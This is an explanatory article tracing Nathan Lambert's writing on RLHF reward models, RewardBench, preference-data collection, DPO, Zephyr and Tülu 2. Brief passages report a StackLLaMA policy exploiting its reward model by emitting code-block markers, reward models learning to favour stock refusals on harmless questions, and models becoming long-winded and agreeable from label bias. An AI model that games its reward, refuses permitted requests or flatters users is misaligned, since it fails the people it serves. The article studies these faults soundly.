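Answer A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. If each pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair splits 67 to 33.

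If the team instead collects far more votes on A against B than on the other two pairs, the model ranks A first, C second and B last. This ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, and it changed only because annotators saw one pair more often than the others. Lambert was therefore right that something is lost, though he didn't show how often such circles occur in real data.

Circles of this kind are a classic subject of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into a decision. In April 2024, Lambert admitted on Interconnects that he had "no idea" such subfields existed until a workshop in Berkeley the previous December. He and other participants later wrote a paper about using the theory in RLHF. Among other things, they suggested recording some characteristics of each annotator and giving them to the reward model along with the text. The model could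 then predict how different people would choose, whereas an ordinary reward model can only learn a blend of their preferences.

### The request for access

Lambert called the reward model the only part of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never been able to study substantively. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leader in the field to offer an API through which researchers could submit texts to its reward model and see the scores without needing a copy of it.

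He illustrated why this mattered with research showing that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that the advice influenced users' judgement. Lambert suspected that the reward model was inconsistent too. The chatbot's answers can't confirm this, because their inconsistency might come from the base model or from randomness in word selection. With access to the reward model, a researcher could submit two opposite answers to a moral dilemma, reword the question, and check whether the same answer still scored higher.

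Lambert thought companies might not have offered this because they believed nobody would use it or feared that competitors would use it to reproduce their models. But he said reward models seemed to carry less of that second risk than the language models, since people were already training other systems on the output of GPT-4 and Claude.

That reply is weaker than it looks. A chatbot's answers show a competitor what the finished model writes, but a reward model would also grade the output of the competitor's own model, which is what PPO and best-of-N sampling need. Capping the number of queries would make this use much harder and still allow an audit, so the objection is stronger against unlimited access than against access for researchers.

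In March, Lambert had suggested another reason why companies might keep quiet. Once a company acknowledges that it is working on a social harm, the public can hold it accountable for doing more, and regulation may follow.

### The paper on history and risks

Lambert developed the March essay into a paper with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a sociologist by training, and Tom Zick, then at Harvard. By the time it came out in October, he had joined the Allen Institute. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces the idea of scoring outcomes from *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, to the equations behind modern reinforcement learning. It argues that RLHF inherited premises from each of these sources and that its users seldom examine them.

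They listed the premises: human preferences exist, all of them can be measured, a higher reward means better behaviour, a best solution exists, and a finite amount of data is enough to find it even in a complex environment. The last two suit control problems, such as using the least energy to move a machine, which have a clearly defined goal that a model of preferences lacks. Some economists reject even the early premises, arguing that people have preferences about their own preferences, or that "preference" is only a convenient label for habits, norms and duties.

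The paper has no experiments, and RLHF can be useful even if not all of its premises are true. A chatbot will improve if the scores rank most pairs of answers sensibly. The argument is stronger against companies that say such a system has learned human values. Lambert and his co-authors chose the term "reward model" because it describes a training target without implying that the model represents values accurately. Lambert told Latent Space that "preference model" annoyed him because nothing in the design reflects what a preference is, whereas a robot's model of motion is at least supposed to mirror real motion.

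They also noted that outsiders attacked and tested finished chatbots at public events, while companies had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

### RewardBench

The Allen Institute built RewardBench to test reward models that anyone could download. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher, so guessing would average 50%. The team looked for pairs with a checkable difference, such as a bug in one of two pieces of code.

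Four sections made up the main set: ordinary chat (358 prompts), hard chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). Older preference datasets counted for half a section in the final score. The team evaluated more than 80 models, including chat models trained with DPO. Such a model implies a reward of its own,

reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

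where β is a fixed setting. Both answers share the same prompt, so the last term cancels, and the two probabilities are enough to compare them.

The best model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall. It got 96.9% on ordinary chat but 76.8% on hard chat, which includes pairs written in a similar style where one answer addresses a slightly different question. Another leading model, Starling-RM-34B, was right on 91.9% of hard pairs from an ordinary chat test but only 31.3% of one set of these trick pairs. That is far worse than guessing, so something in the wrong answers must have raised their scores.

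The safety results came closest to what Lambert had asked for in 2023, because they showed that reward models encode different values. UltraRM-13B ranked a refusal above dangerous text in only 18% of cases. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did so in 93%, but when a harmless question contained an alarming word, it ranked a proper answer above a refusal in only 41.6% of cases. Chatbots trained with these two models would behave very differently.

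RewardBench left most of the 2023 question open, though. A test built on bugs and factual errors can show whether a score tracks mistakes everyone would recognise, but not whose preferences the score reflects when reasonable people disagree.

### Critics and a harder test

The larger doubt was whether a high RewardBench score predicted a better chatbot. Lambert and his colleagues had called testing this the crucial next step, and others soon did it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, RewardBench scores had come to correlate negatively with results after RLHF. The paper was promoting a rival benchmark, but it had checked that benchmark against real RLHF runs, which RewardBench's makers had not yet done with theirs. RewardBench was also getting too easy. By June 2024 it had covered 100 models and the best accuracy had reached 90%, according to Interconnects'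 *RLHF Roundup* (2024).

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, with Lambert as senior author, replaced nearly everything.

| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,985 | 1,865 |
| Answers per prompt | 2 | 4 in most sections |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 25% in most sections |
| Source of prompts | Mostly existing tests | About 70% unpublished questions from real users |
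| Best overall score in the paper | 89.0 | 84.1 |

Models scored about 20 points lower on average. One new section tests exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and even the top-ranked model scored only 66.3% on it.

Another section, Ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1.5. Both right answers outscore the wrong one, but "red" leads "green" by 3 points while "green" leads "brown" by only half a point. Training a chatbot on those scores would push it towards "red" much harder than away from a wrong answer.

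Malik and colleagues also tested whether the scores were useful in practice. The scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-N sampling but were a less reliable guide to PPO training, where a chatbot could get considerably worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models. Choosing the highest-scoring reward model therefore didn't guarantee success. Lambert's point about objective mismatch also applies to his own benchmark, because a reward model can judge answers accurately and still be the wrong one to train a particular chatbot.

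Other researchers kept using both tests. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, calls RewardBench the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on RewardBench and its successor but leaves out Ties, because its method asks a judge to pick one best answer.

None of this is the access that Lambert requested in 2023. In a comment on Raschka's newsletter, apparently Lambert himself wrote that closed models were joining RewardBench to show how far open ones had to go. According to the 2024 paper, the public leaderboard had scores for private companies' reward models, but the team left them out of the paper because nobody else could reproduce them. Claude and Gemini are among the top models in the 2025 results, but only as chatbots asked to judge answers, which any customer can ask them to do. These results don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or any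 other leading laboratory has opened the reward models behind its products to outside researchers.

### Who was reading

Probably few people saw the two essays when they came out. In a year-end review, Interconnects (2023) reported more than 8,000 subscribers, over ten times as many as at the start of the year, so it had begun the year with fewer than a thousand. Monthly views had passed 100,000 a few times. Of the 55 posts Lambert had published, only these two were about reward models, the smallest topic he counted. Neither was on his list of top posts, which began with *Behind the curtain*. He promised to write more about reward models in 2024 because they were central to a research project he was leading.

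Schulman, whose talk on over-optimisation Lambert had written about in 2023, called Interconnects the best blog on RLHF and said he had recommended it as further reading in his talks. His endorsement is undated, so it isn't evidence that specialists were reading the newsletter in 2023. By 2026, Interconnects had over 80,000 subscribers and covered new models, reasoning and the wider open-model field as well as RLHF.

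## Why human preference data was hard to get, and how H4 worked without it

Outsiders who could not inspect a company's reward model could try to train their own, but they needed preference data. In *How RLHF actually works*, published on Interconnects in June 2023, Lambert explained why good data was so scarce. He thought preference data was the most central part of making models that people love, and he knew of few, if any, good open-source preference models.

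### What makes labelling hard

Lambert labelled a batch of answer pairs himself every few months and found the latest "very hard". Both answers in a pair were several paragraphs long and made sense, so the choice usually depended on style. Labellers check facts for only part of the data, if any. When two answers give different dates for an event, labellers often have to rely on intuition.

A reward model trained on these choices learns which answer looks better, and that answer may not be true. Lambert accepted this. He had come to see RLHF as a way to change a model's style, filter topics, and do some "gentle bug squashing" of faults such as repeated phrases. He did not expect it to correct subtle factual errors or teach a model to code.

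There were also too few labellers. Lambert described vendors such as Surge and Scale as extremely backlogged, because many companies wanted to do RLHF and few people wanted to read model output as a job. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, described the same market from the workers' side. Lambert wrote that he had got to know Dzieza while the article was being put together, though it doesn't name him. A worker in Texas, whom Dzieza calls Anna, earned about $14 an hour for talking to DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot and choosing between its answers. She often had to pick the better of two bad answers and explain her choice in writing.

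People in the industry told Dzieza that basic preferences sold for about $1 each, while an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. At $1 each, the 50,000 comparisons mentioned in the December 2022 explainer would cost $50,000. Lambert estimated on Latent Space that Meta had spent $6 million to $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, or roughly $4 to $5 for each of about 1.5 million data points.

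*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. This gave OpenAI more data from each reading, since ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs.

### Refusals and matching prompts

Refusal data is easier to make because nobody has to compare two good answers. A team collects requests that its model should refuse, lets the model answer them, and pairs each answer with a stock refusal labeled as chosen. The reward model learns to score the refusal above the answer. Supervised training on the refusal alone would teach the model to write it, without showing which answers to avoid.

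Lambert didn't know how much of this a team could automate, and he guessed that in practice the work went into the queue at the same vendors. If a stock refusal is preferred in every pair it appears in, the reward model can learn to reward the phrase itself, even in reply to a harmless question. RewardBench later tested for this fault. A team can guard against it by adding pairs in which the request is harmless and the refusal is the rejected answer, but then somebody has to write or find good answers to those requests.

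The prompts for the reinforcement learning stage have to match the data the reward model was trained on. If a reward model has learned only from programming questions and the policy is then trained on medical ones, the scores will be little better than guesses, and the policy will learn to give whatever answers happen to score well. If the prompts cover too little, the policy will miss much of what the reward model learned from the labellers. Lambert's best guess was that this requirement explained why so few groups had released models trained with RLHF. He expected open-source developers to build small, focused preference models, while OpenAI and Anthropic had broad ones.

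### Is 70% agreement a ceiling?

Lambert also thought that disagreement among labellers limited reward models. He wrote that the reward models in papers such as InstructGPT's agreed with labellers only 60–70% of the time because that was probably the most anyone could get from the raw data. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) reports slightly higher figures.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
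| Two labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Two labellers from a separate group | 77.3% |
| Reward model and the labellers it learned from | 72.4% |
| Reward model and labellers it had not learned from | 69.6% |

The reward model agreed with its own labellers almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other, which seems to support Lambert. But agreement between two people and the best possible score for a model are different quantities. As an illustration, suppose each labeller independently picks the majority's answer 80% of the time. Two labellers agree when both pick it or both miss it:

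0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

They therefore agree 68% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority's answer would match 80% of the labels, because only the labeller's choice varies.

The size of this gap depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each labeller picked the majority's answer about 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model could also reach 84%. But labellers would have the same agreement rate if they were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. No model could do better than 72.6% in that case, because it could only guess on the split pairs. Real data probably lies between these extremes, so OpenAI's reward model might have been at its limit or up to about 11 points below it. We can't tell which from the published averages. Lambert was right that noisy labels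 limit a reward model's accuracy, but he put the limit too low and had no way of knowing that reward models had reached it.

### The human data H4 bought

H4 tried to buy human preference data. In autumn 2023, Lambert published a reflection on Interconnects to accompany a newsletter from Hugging Face's ethics group. He wrote that the team had to weigh the interests of the people producing the data and the people who would use the models, as well as society's interest in understanding a technology that was changing work and entertainment.

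H4 wanted datasets like OpenAI's and Anthropic's that it could share with other researchers, so it went to commercial vendors. It could not fully see or control what the vendors paid their workers or how they treated them. Lambert admitted that this concern "did not lead the conversation", because people wanted an open version of ChatGPT so badly. In what he called damage control, the team asked for labellers only in the United States, which cost more.

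That request probably raised pay. Dzieza found that American workers on Scale's platform generally earned $10 to $25 an hour, while pay for the Kenyan workers he interviewed had dropped to between $1 and $3. H4 still learned little from the request about working conditions, and the preferences came from one country.

H4 had intended to release data from several contracts, but legal discussions and what Lambert called corporate loopholes delayed some releases and stopped others. He compared this to buying a sandwich from a shop that then tells you whether you may eat it. The team lost many hours to planning and negotiation. Lambert thought collecting the data in-house would probably have helped, but H4 was unlikely to have the money or time.

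Some of the preference data H4 bought was also poor. Lambert told Latent Space that in much of it labellers had compared two bad answers, because the team was rushing to fulfil a contract, and that H4 didn't know whether it could use the data. Even a correct label on such a pair may give little information about what a good answer looks like. He believed that OpenAI had learned to collect mostly comparisons between good answers.

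Lambert's textbook describes how a team can get into this position. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might provide data weekly for six weeks. The buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. A team new to the work may not have its training and tests ready by then, but the contract obliges it to keep collecting comparisons from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert doesn't name H4 here, though the case resembles his account of what happened there.

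### StackLLaMA: votes as preferences

H4 had already found a source of preferences it didn't have to buy. StackLLaMA, released in April 2023, used data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the person who asked can accept one. A question with 30 answers has 435 possible pairs of answers, so the team took at most ten pairs per question, according to notes on its guide, *StackLlama*.

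Beeching, Belkada and colleagues outline the training in their model card, *Llama-se-rl-peft*. They first trained LLaMA on Stack Exchange text, then trained a reward model to predict which of two answers readers had rated higher, and finally ran reinforcement learning with PPO. Hugging Face calculates in *Using LLaMA models with TRL* that ordinary training of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needs at least 70 gigabytes of memory. The team reduced this by storing the weights in a compact form, which took about 7 gigabytes, and training only small added layers.

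The team released the model after many experiments and failed runs. In some runs, the reward suddenly jumped while the policy wrote little except code-block markers. Answers containing code usually ranked higher on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to score those markers highly, and PPO exploited the error. The team saw this problem fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general.

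Many voters know the subject and some have tried the solution, which gives votes an advantage over the hurried choices Lambert described. But older answers have had longer to collect votes, and readers can see the current score before they vote. The data also covers only the kinds of questions people ask on those sites. The guide left comparison with other models as a next step, so StackLLaMA is better evidence that the full RLHF process could be run in the open than that the process produced a better assistant.

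### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model. For any given reward, a formula describes the policy that does this best:

best policy's probability = starting model's probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Z is too expensive to calculate, since there are so many possible answers, but it depends only on the prompt. Rearranging the formula gives the implied reward that RewardBench used for DPO models, with β × log Z as the term that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that a team can calculate from the policy and the starting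 model alone:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(ratio for chosen) − log(ratio for rejected)])

Each ratio is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The two models are identical when training begins, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer 100 times as likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.34. A 100-fold change can come from small changes per token, since raising each token's probability by 1% makes a 463-token answer about 100 times as likely.

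Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text. Because the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, it can fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further.

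DPO needs no new answers during training, which suited a small team, but its inventors had tested it only on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In his June essay, Lambert was excited about the method and thought it "could work well at smaller scales" where the data had a clearly defined range. He limited his hopes to small models, though he didn't predict that DPO would fail on large ones, and he stressed in the same essay how much Anthropic's RLHF had gained from larger models.

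### Zephyr: AI labels and DPO

In October 2023, H4 combined DPO with AI feedback (preference labels from a language model) in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a paper with Lambert as third author. The team started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5, for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on all of UltraChat made mistakes with capital letters and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. Lambert had warned in June that this kind of imitation data makes models less helpful. The team filtered the collection down to about 200,000 conversations.

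The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models. GPT-4 had scored every answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. H4 used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and randomly picked one of the other three as the rejected one. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer would have made the pairs too easy and less varied. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors.

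Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer over an older OpenAI model's, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding.

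H4 also trained Mistral in four ways to see what each step added:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

These results fit Lambert's argument in June that RLHF works when comparisons provide something that supervised training misses. Training the model on only the best answers made it worse, while training it on the same answers paired with weaker ones raised its MT-Bench score. But Tunstall and colleagues overstated the result when they reported a large increase on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gain was 0.4 points, and each score had an uncertainty of about 1.2. The released model, which had three passes of DPO, scored higher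 on both tests.

GPT-4 had also judged both tests, and the team acknowledged that it tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output. The bias towards length is worth taking seriously because Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval were on average two and a half times as long as GPT-4's, according to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an Allen Institute paper that Lambert co-wrote after leaving Hugging Face. When Ivison, Wang and colleagues ran the test with a fixed version of GPT-4 as judge, Zephyr won 86.3% of the time.

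H4 acknowledged that it had done no safety work on Zephyr. Ivison and colleagues found that Zephyr produced toxic output 64% of the time on ToxiGen, a test designed to elicit hateful text, while Llama 2 Chat almost never did. The AI labels can't be the whole explanation, because training the institute's own 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the same UltraFeedback data cut its toxic output from 7% to 0.5%.

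### Tülu 2: DPO at 70 billion parameters

H4 had left open whether its method would work on much larger models. Ivison and colleagues answered this within weeks by applying Zephyr's settings to their Tülu 2 models, including a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. To their surprise, the settings worked on these models too, and training stayed stable. The largest run took about a week on 512 Google TPU cores.

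DPO raised the largest model's AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1%, and the resulting model had the best MT-Bench score of any open model at the time. But its score for answering questions in several languages fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over all the tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The paper's claim that DPO improved open-ended writing "without degrading model capabilities" is therefore too generous. Still, Tülu 2 showed that DPO could train a large model, so Lambert's expectations in June had been too modest.

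### Human and AI labels since 2023

AI labels were attractive mainly because they were cheap. A Latent Space host said a GPT-4 label cost about a tenth of a cent, a thousandth of Dzieza's $1. Lambert added that GPT-4 might also be more accurate, at about 80% against 60–70% for people. But he described the human figure as "agreement or accuracy", two measures that differ by 12 points in the earlier illustration. That difference could explain some or all of GPT-4's apparent lead, depending on what its labels were compared with. Lambert still thought human-written answers were much better than synthetic ones for supervised training.

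In 2024, he reported on Interconnects how different preference data had affected a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. DPO raised the model's average score by 1.3 points with Anthropic's human-labelled data and by 2.9 points with UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. Replacing DPO with PPO on UltraFeedback added another 1.2 points, so the choice of data made more difference than the choice of algorithm. The results don't isolate the effect of using GPT-4 rather than people as labellers, because the two datasets also had different prompts and answers, and Anthropic's was older.

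In his 2026 textbook, Lambert doesn't say whether human or AI feedback is better overall. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data, which can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Some tasks need neither human nor AI judges, because a program can pair a correct answer to a math problem with a wrong one, or a poem that follows an instruction about its first letters with one that doesn't. Companies now use people more for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

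The textbook also advises collecting preferences on answers from the model in training or a close relative, because each model has its own writing style. UltraFeedback doesn't meet that standard because its answers come from a mixture of other models. AI feedback makes the standard easier to meet, since a model can label a new batch of answers quickly, while a vendor may need weeks of notice. Human labels also have known faults. People tend to favour long answers and ones that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices can learn to be long-winded and agreeable.

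Buyers of human labels may not be getting human judgement. One Kenyan worker told Dzieza in 2023 that he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. The leading companies have not made public how much they now rely on each kind of label. According to the textbook, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent human datasets are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Vendors' standard contracts still often forbid buyers to release the data.
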